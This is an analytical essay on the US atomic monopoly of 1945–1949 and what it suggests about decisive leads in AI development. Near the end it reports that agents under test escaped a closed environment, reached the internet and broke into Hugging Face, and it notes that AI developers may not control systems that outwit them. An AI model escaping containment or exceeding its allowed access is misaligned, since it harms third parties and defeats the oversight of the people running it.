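In May 1949 a committee of six officers, two from each service, estimated what an atomic offensive would do to the Soviet Union. Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force led the committee. It reviewed a plan called Trojan, which began with attacks on 70 urban areas in about 30 days.

The committee assumed that every planned bomb would reach its target area and that half would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. Its instructions excluded the question of how many bombers would get through, so the results describe a complete success. Harmon, Rice and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, expected the following:

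- Soviet industry would lose 30 to 40% of its capacity, though not permanently.
- As many as 2.7 million people would die, and there would be four million other casualties.
- The Soviet government would not surrender, and its hold on the population would not be critically weakened.
- Most Soviet people would become more willing to fight.
- Soviet forces could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although they would later run short of fuel and equipment.

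The prediction that the Soviet Union would fight on is plausible because the country had lost about ten times as many people in the war against Germany without surrendering. The Joint Chiefs accepted most of the conclusions, but added that the oil industry would suffer more than the average suggested and that the psychological findings were only informed opinion.

Harmon and colleagues considered the bomb the only means of quickly doing serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and they called the advantages of using it early "transcending". They expected it to help win a long war in which armies and navies would also have to fight. By this estimate, even in the last months of the monopoly, when the stockpile was more than ten times as large as in 1947, the United States did not have a decisive strategic advantage.

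An attack aimed only at the Soviet bomb project would have needed far fewer weapons. But American intelligence knew little about the project's plants.

### Atomic diplomacy in 1945

A weapon can be useful in negotiations even if its owner never fires it. In *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), the historian Gar Alperovitz argued that negotiating leverage was a main purpose of the bomb from the start. On his account, Truman put off a confrontation with Stalin over Eastern Europe until the bomb was ready, then used it on Japan, which was already close to surrender, largely to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with.

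Bernstein agrees that American leaders expected the bomb to impress the Soviet Union, and that this gave them one more reason not to look for other ways to end the war. But their main aim was to defeat Japan quickly and save American lives, and he thinks they would have used the bomb in the same way if the Soviet Union had not existed. They had assumed for years that they would use it once it was ready, and Truman saw no strong reason to stop.

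Other historians denied that the United States practiced atomic diplomacy after Hiroshima, since it never made an explicit threat. Bernstein thinks a definition that requires an explicit threat is too narrow. Secretary of War Henry Stimson wrote in his diary that Secretary of State James Byrnes was counting on the bomb to help him at a conference of foreign ministers in London that September. Byrnes had no reason to mislead Stimson, who opposed this approach.

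At the conference the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket. Byrnes joked that he would pull one out if Molotov did not stop stalling. Molotov laughed. The conference ended without agreement, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, told Truman that the bomb had overshadowed it. The American ambassador in Moscow thought Molotov had been aggressive partly because the bomb had revived the Soviet leaders' old insecurity.

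Bulgaria is the clearest case in which the atomic monopoly may have won a concession. In August 1945 the Soviet Union let the Bulgarian government postpone an election and allow more non-communist candidates. Bernstein says only that the bomb may have helped, and an American newspaper at the time also credited Truman's firmness and the US Navy. Communists still had full control of Bulgaria within a few years.

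The bomb seems to have changed American policy more than Soviet policy. Bernstein argues that without it the United States would probably have reluctantly accepted Soviet control of Eastern Europe sooner. American leaders instead asked for more, but were unwilling to go to war when the Soviet Union refused.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States also made a conditional offer to give up its monopoly. The idea of international control was older than the bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union before an arms race began. Roosevelt appeared to agree, but a few weeks later he and Winston Churchill decided to keep the project secret and have Bohr watched. Bernstein regards the wartime policy as a missed opportunity to find out whether the Soviet Union would cooperate. The secrecy lost the United States some trust and did not keep the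 project from Stalin, whose spies had already told him about it.

By March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had worked out a plan for an international authority that would own or control the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries would not have to trust one another's promises, because any national mine or enrichment plant would itself be a warning sign.

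The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country should be able to veto them. Under his plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working and hand over knowledge and facilities in stages.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. The Americans would have lost their bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building its own. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors to its territory and stop its project while the United States still had a stockpile. If the agreement then broke down, the Americans would have had bombs and experienced engineers, and the Soviets would have had neither.

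At the end of December the UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

More flexible terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Although Baruch's position on the veto made refusal easier, Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and accepting inspection would have exposed much more than uranium plants. The monopoly did not give the United States enough leverage to impose the plan. The Soviet Union could reject it, keep working on its own bomb and expect a better bargaining position in a few years.

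### The Berlin blockade

In June 1948 the Soviet Union directly challenged the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, by closing the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin. American, British and French troops held this part of the city, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany.

Truman supplied Berlin by air instead of sending an armed convoy. In July 1948 he sent about 60 B-29s to Britain, and newspapers described them as atomic bombers. None had the modifications needed to carry an atomic bomb, and the bombs stayed in the United States. That month Truman refused to give the military custody of the stockpile. In September he told Secretary of Defense James Forrestal that he prayed he would never have to use the bomb again but would do so if necessary.

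The blockade lasted ten months after the bombers arrived. Stalin lifted it in May 1949, when the airlift had brought the city through the winter and a Western counter-blockade was hurting the economy of eastern Germany. The bombers may have helped limit the crisis, since Soviet forces never shot down the transport planes. But the Soviet Union had other reasons to avoid a war, and the Americans were just as careful despite their monopoly.

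### Soviet conduct during the monopoly

The Soviet Union gave up little of what it had gained in the war. Communist parties took control across Eastern Europe between 1945 and 1948, ending with a coup in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. Soviet troops did leave northern Iran in May 1946. Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. Iran had offered Stalin an oil agreement and complained to the United Nations, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that the atomic monopoly influenced him.

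Stalin publicly played down the atomic bomb, telling a British journalist in September 1946 that it could frighten people with weak nerves but could not decide a war. This was partly a pose, since he was spending heavily to get one, but the Harmon committee reached a similar conclusion three years later.

The Soviet Union did not invade Western Europe, perhaps partly because of the bomb, but American military leaders doubted that the Soviets wanted to invade. In April 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower predicted on behalf of the Joint Chiefs that the Soviet Union would not start a war within five years except by stupidity or blunder.

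The monopoly brought a more definite benefit at home by letting the United States demobilise quickly and spend money on rebuilding Western Europe instead of on a large army. Forrestal, according to Abrahamson, called this "a calculated risk", and he relied partly on the bomb to cover it. The bomb helped the United States save money and reassure its allies, but it had much less effect on what the Soviet Union did in territory it already held.

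### The case for preventive war

Some people thought the United States should use its monopoly before it ended. They believed that a hostile Soviet Union would eventually have atomic bombs too, and that whoever struck first would have an enormous advantage because no defence could stop every bomber. If war was likely anyway, they argued, it would be less terrible while only one side had the bomb.

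Groves made a version of this argument in a memorandum of January 1946. He wrote that a realistic United States would not allow any country with which it was not firmly allied to have atomic weapons, and that if such a country tried to make them, the United States would destroy its capacity to do so. In 1948 Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in London that the West should threaten to destroy Soviet cities unless the Soviets left Berlin and eastern Germany.

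Between 1945 and 1948, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times that the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. He thought Stalin would probably give in. Russell mainly proposed an ultimatum, though people often list him among the advocates of preventive war. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the threat would have been credible only if the West was prepared to attack.

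The best-known call for preventive war comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who supposedly asked why the United States should bomb the Soviets tomorrow rather than today, or at five o'clock rather than at one. *Life* magazine printed the remark in 1957, after his death, and writers usually date it to 1950. Von Neumann did favour preventive war, but the quotation is poor evidence of what he said during the monopoly.

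Many of the boldest military statements also came after the monopoly ended. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews said in August 1950 that the United States should be willing to start a war to "compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards, General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force removed him from his post.

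The idea had reached the government earlier. In April 1948 Admiral Ralph Ofstie advocated a largely atomic preventive war in a classified memorandum. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini had already urged the country to redefine aggression so that its forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider this, and they bracketed the relevant paragraphs in the report they sent him so that he would look at them carefully.

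Gentile treats all of these as support for preventive war, but striking an enemy that is about to attack is different from striking one because it may become dangerous in several years. The Bikini board was mostly concerned with an imminent attack, although its broad definition of aggression could have covered both. Anderson went further in a 1947 report, writing that an enemy committed an act of war merely by building a force meant to destroy the United States. The war plans do not show an intention to attack first. Trojan, for example, assumed that Soviet aggression had already forced the United States into war.

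Truman rejected preventive war. He wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." In April 1950 NSC-68, a major review of national strategy, gave him two reasons against it. Many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and the attack would probably neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor stop its army from overrunning much of Europe and Asia.

### Why the United States did not attack

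Historians and commentators usually attribute American restraint to the shortage of bombs, moral and political objections, or the belief that there was plenty of time.

The shortage of bombs explains much about the first three years. With 13 cores and about two dozen suitable aircraft in 1947, the United States could have destroyed several cities but not defeated the Soviet Union. But Truman did not know how few bombs there were until that year, so the exact number cannot explain his earlier caution. As early as October 5, 1945, when his budget director reminded him that he had an atomic bomb up his sleeve, Truman replied, "I am not sure it can ever be used."

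The shortage was also partly the government's choice. In 1948 the armed services asked for $29 billion for the coming budget year, but Truman had set a limit of $15 billion. Battle says Truman refused to raise it because he feared that visible rearmament would provoke the Soviets into war. A president who meant to exploit the monopoly would probably have spent more on bombs and bombers.

Moral and political objections applied mainly to starting a war. The American government had destroyed two Japanese cities, and its plans for a war with the Soviet Union called for bombing dozens of Soviet ones. But Truman disliked the bomb, and told his advisers in July 1948 that it killed women and children and was not an ordinary military weapon. Bernstein thinks Truman also expected the public to oppose using it unless the Soviets attacked Western Europe or the United States. Few Americans cared enough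 about Eastern Europe to fight for it.

Allies also limited what the United States could do. In a 1943 agreement, Roosevelt promised not to use the bomb against anyone without British consent, and the agreement remained in force until January 1948. Even after that, American bombers depended on British bases. Britain was within easy reach of Soviet aircraft, so it had good reason to oppose an attack that was not in response to Soviet aggression.

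As late as July 1949 the government expected its atomic monopoly to last about four more years, so it had little reason to make a terrible decision at once. But Lieutenant General Albert Wedemeyer, the Army's director of plans, had warned in January 1947 that the Soviets would have atomic weapons within a few years.

All three explanations fit the years up to 1948, so those years cannot show which mattered most. The year after the Soviet test is more informative. The forecasts had proved wrong, and the American stockpile grew from 170 to 299 bombs, while the Soviet Union had very few bombs and no reliable way to deliver them to the United States. If the shortage of bombs and the belief that there was plenty of time had been the only obstacles, the case for attacking should have become much stronger. Public calls for preventive war grew louder, but the government rejected them and dismissed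 Anderson.

This suggests that political and moral restraint was an important cause, but it does not prove that restraint alone would have been enough. Officials still doubted that an attack would bring victory, and even a few Soviet bombs could have destroyed cities in Western Europe. Nobody knows what Truman would have done if his advisers had promised a quick and nearly bloodless success.

### Other countries that defied nuclear powers

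Like the Soviet Union, other countries have defied nuclear-armed opponents without having nuclear weapons themselves. China fought the United States in Korea in 1950, Egypt attacked Israeli forces in 1973, and Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1991.

The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to force an opponent to change its behaviour. They found that nuclear-armed states succeeded no more often than others. They argue that nuclear weapons are good for deterring attacks but poorly suited to making demands. A bomb cannot occupy a disputed territory, and using one over a limited issue would harm its owner so much that the opponent may not believe the threat. The American experience in Eastern Europe fits this explanation well.

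The comparison may understate how much nuclear weapons help, because it leaves out countries that gave way out of fear before anyone openly threatened them. Nuclear powers may also make threats in harder disputes. *Winning with the Bomb* (2009), by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, covers international crises more broadly and finds that nuclear-armed states were more likely to prevail against opponents without nuclear weapons. The two studies count different things, so both could be right if the bomb helps its owner in a crisis without making its explicit demands more effective.

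Paul Avey's *Tempting Fate* (2019) argues that countries without nuclear weapons try to make a confrontation with a nuclear power safe enough by keeping the dispute below the level at which nuclear use would be worthwhile. They may limit their aims and their use of force, look for powerful friends, or rely on international opposition to nuclear weapons. A strong country has to be more careful than a weak one, because it poses a greater threat to its opponent's survival and a war with it could become serious enough for the nuclear power to use the bomb.

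The Soviet Union was the strongest country in Avey's cases, and Stalin's behaviour over Berlin fits the argument. He put pressure on the Western powers without firing at them by closing the land routes, and he left the air routes open. To use force, the Americans would have had to start the fighting themselves.

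## How far the atomic case applies to AI

The American atomic monopoly offers support to both sides of the debate over whether competition among AI developers prevents a decisive lead. The Soviet Union, a determined rival, caught up in about four years despite great American secrecy, and the United States never dominated the world. But the United States gained its monopoly even though other countries had competing bomb programmes, and some people think it had a decisive advantage and chose not to use it. Each of these lessons applies to AI only in part.

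### A rival that caught up

The Soviet bomb is good evidence that secrecy can't protect a lead for long against a large state that is determined to catch up. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Ord thinks an AI project's key ideas would also leak, even if it were as well guarded as Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind. The leader would then have little time for safety research, so Ord rejects plans to leave it until just before someone builds powerful AI.

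In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) uses the same history to argue that a lead can last. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. The two readings are compatible, since spies could deliver ideas but not reactors or uranium. The Soviet example is therefore more encouraging for trailing AI developers that lack ideas than for those that lack chips.

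Most countries never repeated the Soviet success. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries could have nuclear weapons within a decade, but only nine have them today. These figures come from a critique of the nuclear analogy in Foreign Affairs, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian. American pressure stopped South Korea and Taiwan, the cost put off Sweden and Switzerland, and Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes of Iraq and Syria. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined enough to resist outside pressure and built the bomb. The technology did not spread by itself, though a follower could catch up if it was willing to pay and nobody stopped it.

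The Soviet Union also had a fixed target. A working copy of the 1945 American design was enough to end the monopoly, whatever the Americans had invented since. An AI developer, however, is still behind if it has only reached the level the leader had reached a year earlier.

### A leader that did not dominate

The United States had no atomic rival until August 1949, so competition from another atomic power can't explain its restraint before then. The monopoly therefore doesn't directly support the claim that having several AI developers prevents domination. It is better evidence that a country can be the only one with the world's most powerful weapon and still be unable or unwilling to dominate.

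Soviet conventional forces did limit the United States, since they could have overrun most of Western Europe. Rivals' nuclear arsenals would limit an AI leader much more. The United States did not come to dominate even though the two conditions that Katzke and Futerman set for a decisive military advantage were easier to meet in 1945 than they are now, because the atomic bomb was a sudden leap and there was no nuclear deterrent to defeat.

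An atomic bomb can only destroy things, which made it a poor tool for controlling what happened in Eastern Europe. Advanced AI might also run factories, guard borders and monitor a defeated rival's data centres, so the failure of atomic diplomacy is weak evidence about what a lead in AI could achieve.

### Several programmes and one bomb

Ord describes the wartime bomb projects as something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers tried to build a bomb. Only the American project succeeded before the war ended, so having many competitors does not by itself prevent a monopoly.

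The wartime atomic projects were very unequal. The Manhattan Project had more than a thousand times as many people as the Japanese project, whereas the compute of the five largest American AI developers differs by less than a factor of three. The wartime projects therefore provide little evidence about what happens among these companies.

The comparison fits countries somewhat better. Since 2022 the United States has received more than seven times as much new AI computing power as China. The Soviet Union closed a much larger gap by putting hundreds of thousands of people to work after Hiroshima. China would find it harder to expand so quickly, because extra workers can't make up for chips it can't buy or make in sufficient numbers.

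Britain's decision to join the American project is relevant too, because it made one of the strongest competitors part of the leader's team.

### Whether the United States had a decisive advantage

In an online discussion of how abruptly nuclear weapons arrived, Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who disagreed with Kokotajlo about copying, guessed that the four-year American lead was enough for a decisive strategic advantage and that a two-year lead would not have been. He thought the United States could probably have prevented the Soviet Union from building a bomb but "didn't push it". He also asked people who knew the history better to correct him.

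The computer scientist Wei Dai took the same side and cited von Neumann's support for preventive war. Dai guessed that the United States held back because killing millions of people in an attack that nobody could call self-defence would have been politically unacceptable. Dai concluded that whether a lead is decisive depends partly on its holder's values, since a ruthless government might dominate with weapons that would not be enough for a more scrupulous one.

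Others replied that the United States had too few bombs. As late as 1948 it had fewer than 100, and slow bombers would have had to carry them past the new jet fighters. One participant added that an attack on Moscow would have brought the Soviet army into Western Europe, and that the Soviet bomb project was spread over secret sites the Americans could not have found. This participant thought the Americans had an advantage but could not have been sure it was decisive, and that an advantage they could be sure of would have taken ten years to build rather than four.

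A defender of Christiano's view answered that the stockpile was small because the US government had chosen not to exploit its lead. If the United States had kept up wartime production, it would have had more bombs and aircraft. It also needed only to make the Soviet Union surrender, not to destroy it, and the defender thought a dozen well-maintained bombs would have been enough for that in 1948 if they hit Moscow and the main centres of war production.

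The point about production is good, since Truman limited military spending and most of the wartime scientists had gone home. The claim about surrender is much less convincing, because the Harmon committee expected the Soviet government to keep fighting even after a far larger attack.

The participants also disagreed about whether a victory would have lasted. After stopping the Soviet Union, the United States would also have had to stop Britain, China and India. The defender thought this would be possible if American inspectors could go wherever they liked. Someone replied that inspectors have to know where to look, and that in 1968 the CIA still thought Israel might start a weapons programme in the next several years, although Israel had built a bomb in 1966.

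The evidence from the stockpile and the war plans better supports those who doubted that the advantage was decisive for most of the monopoly. Christiano's view would be more plausible if the government had begun preparing in 1945, because it might then have had enough bombs, aircraft and information by 1948 or 1949. A technological lead can thus give a country the chance to build a decisive advantage without giving it one immediately.

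### Differences between the bomb and AI

The table compares the two technologies and shows how each difference affects an AI lead. "Easier" and "harder" are relative to the atomic monopoly.

| Feature | Atomic bomb, 1945–1949 | AI in 2026 | Keeping a lead | Using a lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Several kilograms of fissile material | Almost nothing to copy, but chips to run it | Harder | Easier |
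| Time from invention to mass use | About four years to reach 170 bombs | Days for software, years for factories and weapons | Harder | Easier on computers |
| Scarce input | Uranium, which proved common | Advanced chips | Easier | Easier for countries with chips |
| Visibility to rivals | Dust from a test revealed it within days | Companies can hide their best models | Easier | Unclear |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private companies | Harder | Harder |
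| Kind of progress | One threshold | Mostly gradual | Easier | Harder |
| Speeds up its own development | No | Yes | Easier | Easier |
| Opponents with nuclear weapons | None | Several | Little effect | Harder |

A country whose spies stole the complete plans for an atomic bomb still had years of work to do to build one. An AI model is a file, and whoever obtains it can copy, transfer and adapt it, as the Romanian broadcaster Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”* notes. This makes a lead in AI easier to steal than the atomic lead was, but also quicker to use, because the leader can run as many copies as its chips allow on the day training ends.

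One participant in the discussion with Christiano thought the bomb was a poor analogy for AI because software needs no mass production. Another objected that an AI would still have to act on the physical world to do serious harm, and a third replied that it could do plenty of harm through computers alone. The third is right about hacking, but the leader in AI would still need factories to make drones and missile interceptors, as the Americans did to make bombs.

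Advanced chips are easier to deny to a rival than uranium, which proved too common to control, because chips must be made in factories that take years to build. But chips are harder for inspectors to find because they aren't radioactive, and companies can rent them abroad. According to research cited by Hatz, the release of a trained model's weights has no nuclear parallel. Such a release could undermine controls on hardware.

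Rivals would find it harder to detect an important AI advance than an atomic test. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that superintelligence would leave nothing like the radioactive dust that revealed the first Soviet bomb. Even with that evidence, some American officials refused to believe that the monopoly was over. A hidden AI lead would last longer because followers would not know what to copy. But the leader could not be sure how far ahead it was, which might make it hesitate to use its advantage. Anyone can test today's released models, which makes them much easier to assess than the Soviet project was, so this problem mainly concerns models that companies keep to themselves.

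Private ownership works against secrecy because AI companies earn money by distributing their models as widely as they can, whereas governments keep nuclear weapons under guard. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a War on the Rocks article, considers this one of the main weaknesses of the analogy. A company also has no army to exploit a lead with. But AI executives answer mainly to investors, while voters can remove a president and Congress can impeach one, so Truman's restraint doesn't guarantee that a company's chief executive would show the same.

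A nearly finished atomic bomb is useless, so the Soviet Union had no atomic weapon until it completed its first bomb. An AI developer a few months behind the leader already has most of the leader's abilities and can use them to defend itself. A small lead in AI is therefore worth less than a small lead in the race for the first bomb. But some AI abilities arrive suddenly, as the newest models' success on AISI's hardest hacking test showed. And because AI progress is gradual, a follower can't end the leader's advantage by catching up once.

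The difference that matters most for keeping a lead is that AI can speed up AI research. American bombs did not help design better bombs, and building more of them did not put the Soviet Union further behind. If this feedback becomes strong in AI research, the gap in ability can keep growing while a follower tries to catch up. The atomic monopoly provides no evidence about how such a race would end.

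An AI leader might also lose control of its own technology. Rehman notes that nuclear security mainly requires controlling people, whereas AI developers must also control a system that might outwit them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a closed environment set up their own message board, found a way onto the internet and broke into the company Hugging Face to get information for their task. A government that ran thousands of such agents against a rival could not be certain they would do only what it wanted.

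### The length of a lead

It would be a mistake to conclude from the monopoly that any lead shorter than four years is harmless. A lead can be used only during the time that remains once its holder has turned the technology into usable force:

time left to use the lead = lag − time needed for conversion

The American monopoly lasted 49 months, from the first American test to the first Soviet test. The American stockpile passed General Norstad's minimum of 123 bombs between 35 and 47 months into that period. By that measure, the United States had enough bombs only during the last two to 14 months of its monopoly.

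If the monopoly had been a few years shorter or longer, the United States would have had a very different number of bombs when it ended. If the Soviet Union had tested its bomb two years earlier, the United States would have had about 13. If the test had come in mid-1953, as the CIA expected, it would probably have had more than the 466 bombs in Norstad's highest estimate. If spies saved the Soviet Union one or two years, they took away most of the time when the Americans could have used their monopoly.

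The same calculation gives very different results for AI. The best models can break into a small simulated company network within a day, so a leader planning cyberattacks could use almost all of a three-month lead. A leader that needed three years to build drone factories would lose that lead long before it finished. If AI made construction 12 times as fast, the factories would be ready just as the lead ended.

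Kokotajlo made a similar conversion in 2019. He believed that at several points since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If progress became 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would give the same advantage, and at 100 times, a lead of about four months would. The four-year atomic lead would correspond to about five months at the slower of those speeds and about two weeks at the faster.

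Kokotajlo later found that his argument had mistakenly treated a lead in secret ideas as a lead in time. If everyone finds ideas ten times as fast, a leader needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. A leader that gets most of its ideas from public research may therefore extend its lead in ideas slightly while its lead in time shrinks a lot. Kokotajlo still thought a short lead could be enough when progress is fast, but he was less confident that anyone would keep one.

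His conversion also assumes that everything speeds up as much as research does, but chip factories, army training and political decisions may speed up much less. A leader could then be far ahead in research and still lack the time to turn its discoveries into power.

### The dispute over the analogy

The people who build and govern AI often compare it with nuclear weapons. Amodei recommends a history of the atomic bomb to Anthropic's employees and has compared himself with Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction. In February 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

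Gibbons thinks such language is steering policy in the wrong direction, and points to the origins of the original project. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb. Einstein later called signing it his greatest regret. Germany never seriously attempted to build one, so the Americans spent most of the war racing a rival that was barely competing. A government that exaggerates how close its rival is to superintelligence could make the same mistake.

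The Foreign Affairs article, which is mainly about nuclear treaties and inspections, argues that people who want to copy them for AI overrate their success, because avoiding nuclear war also took luck and the spread of the bomb often slowed for other reasons. It adds that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. This is also relevant to the atomic monopoly, because Stalin began his crash programme only after Hiroshima. Without such a shock, a government that has fallen behind in AI might respond too late.

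Rehman also points out that the effects of the bomb were immediate and visible to everyone, while electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread through the economy. A country's ability to absorb such a technology often matters more than having invented it. If advanced AI spreads in the same way, a lead in building models will bring less power than the nuclear comparison suggests. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object on practical grounds that the nuclear framework raises expectations too high and draws attention away from rules for particular industries.

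Hatz defends the analogy after reviewing 43 works that use it. Many of them don't assume that AI and nuclear weapons are alike. Some borrow concepts from nuclear strategy, as Hendrycks and his co-authors did when they adapted mutual assured destruction to AI projects. Others use the history to identify mistakes to avoid. For example, the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American superiority permanent, and a country behind in AI may likewise reject any agreement that locks in the leader's advantage. Others cite the bold proposals of the 1940s to show that governments have seriously considered giving up control of a powerful technology.

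The history of nuclear weapons can provide useful concepts and warnings for AI even if the two cases differ. But to predict that a trailing AI developer will catch up because the Soviet Union did, one has to show that the causes of the Soviet success are also present in AI development.

Other defenders draw on the later Cold War, when both sides had the bomb. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a paper for the American research institute RAND, warns against an all-out race driven by the belief that the first country with human-level AI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It proposes making the US AI industry more resilient instead. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth compares the AI race to the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches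 in a room full of petrol. The comparison is useful for thinking about accidents and brinkmanship between near-equals, but it does not help much in predicting what one side would do if it alone had a match.

### What one case can establish

The atomic monopoly is only one case, but that is enough to disprove two general rules: that several competing programmes always prevent a monopoly, and that the sole owner of a revolutionary weapon always comes to dominate the world.

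One case can't show how likely an outcome is. Even if nine out of ten such monopolies ended in domination, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the only one in history did not. The outcome of the American monopoly should make domination seem somewhat less likely, but the risk could still be very high.

The causes of American restraint are also hard to separate, because we can't observe the same period with a different president or a larger stockpile. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do it. By then the United States had lost its monopoly and the Soviet Union could retaliate, so this decision does little to explain the earlier restraint.

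The evidence about building the bomb is better than the evidence about using a monopoly on it. Five countries tried to build a bomb during the war, so historians can compare what held each of them back. Only one country has had to decide what to do with an atomic monopoly, and one president was responsible for that decision for nearly all of that time.
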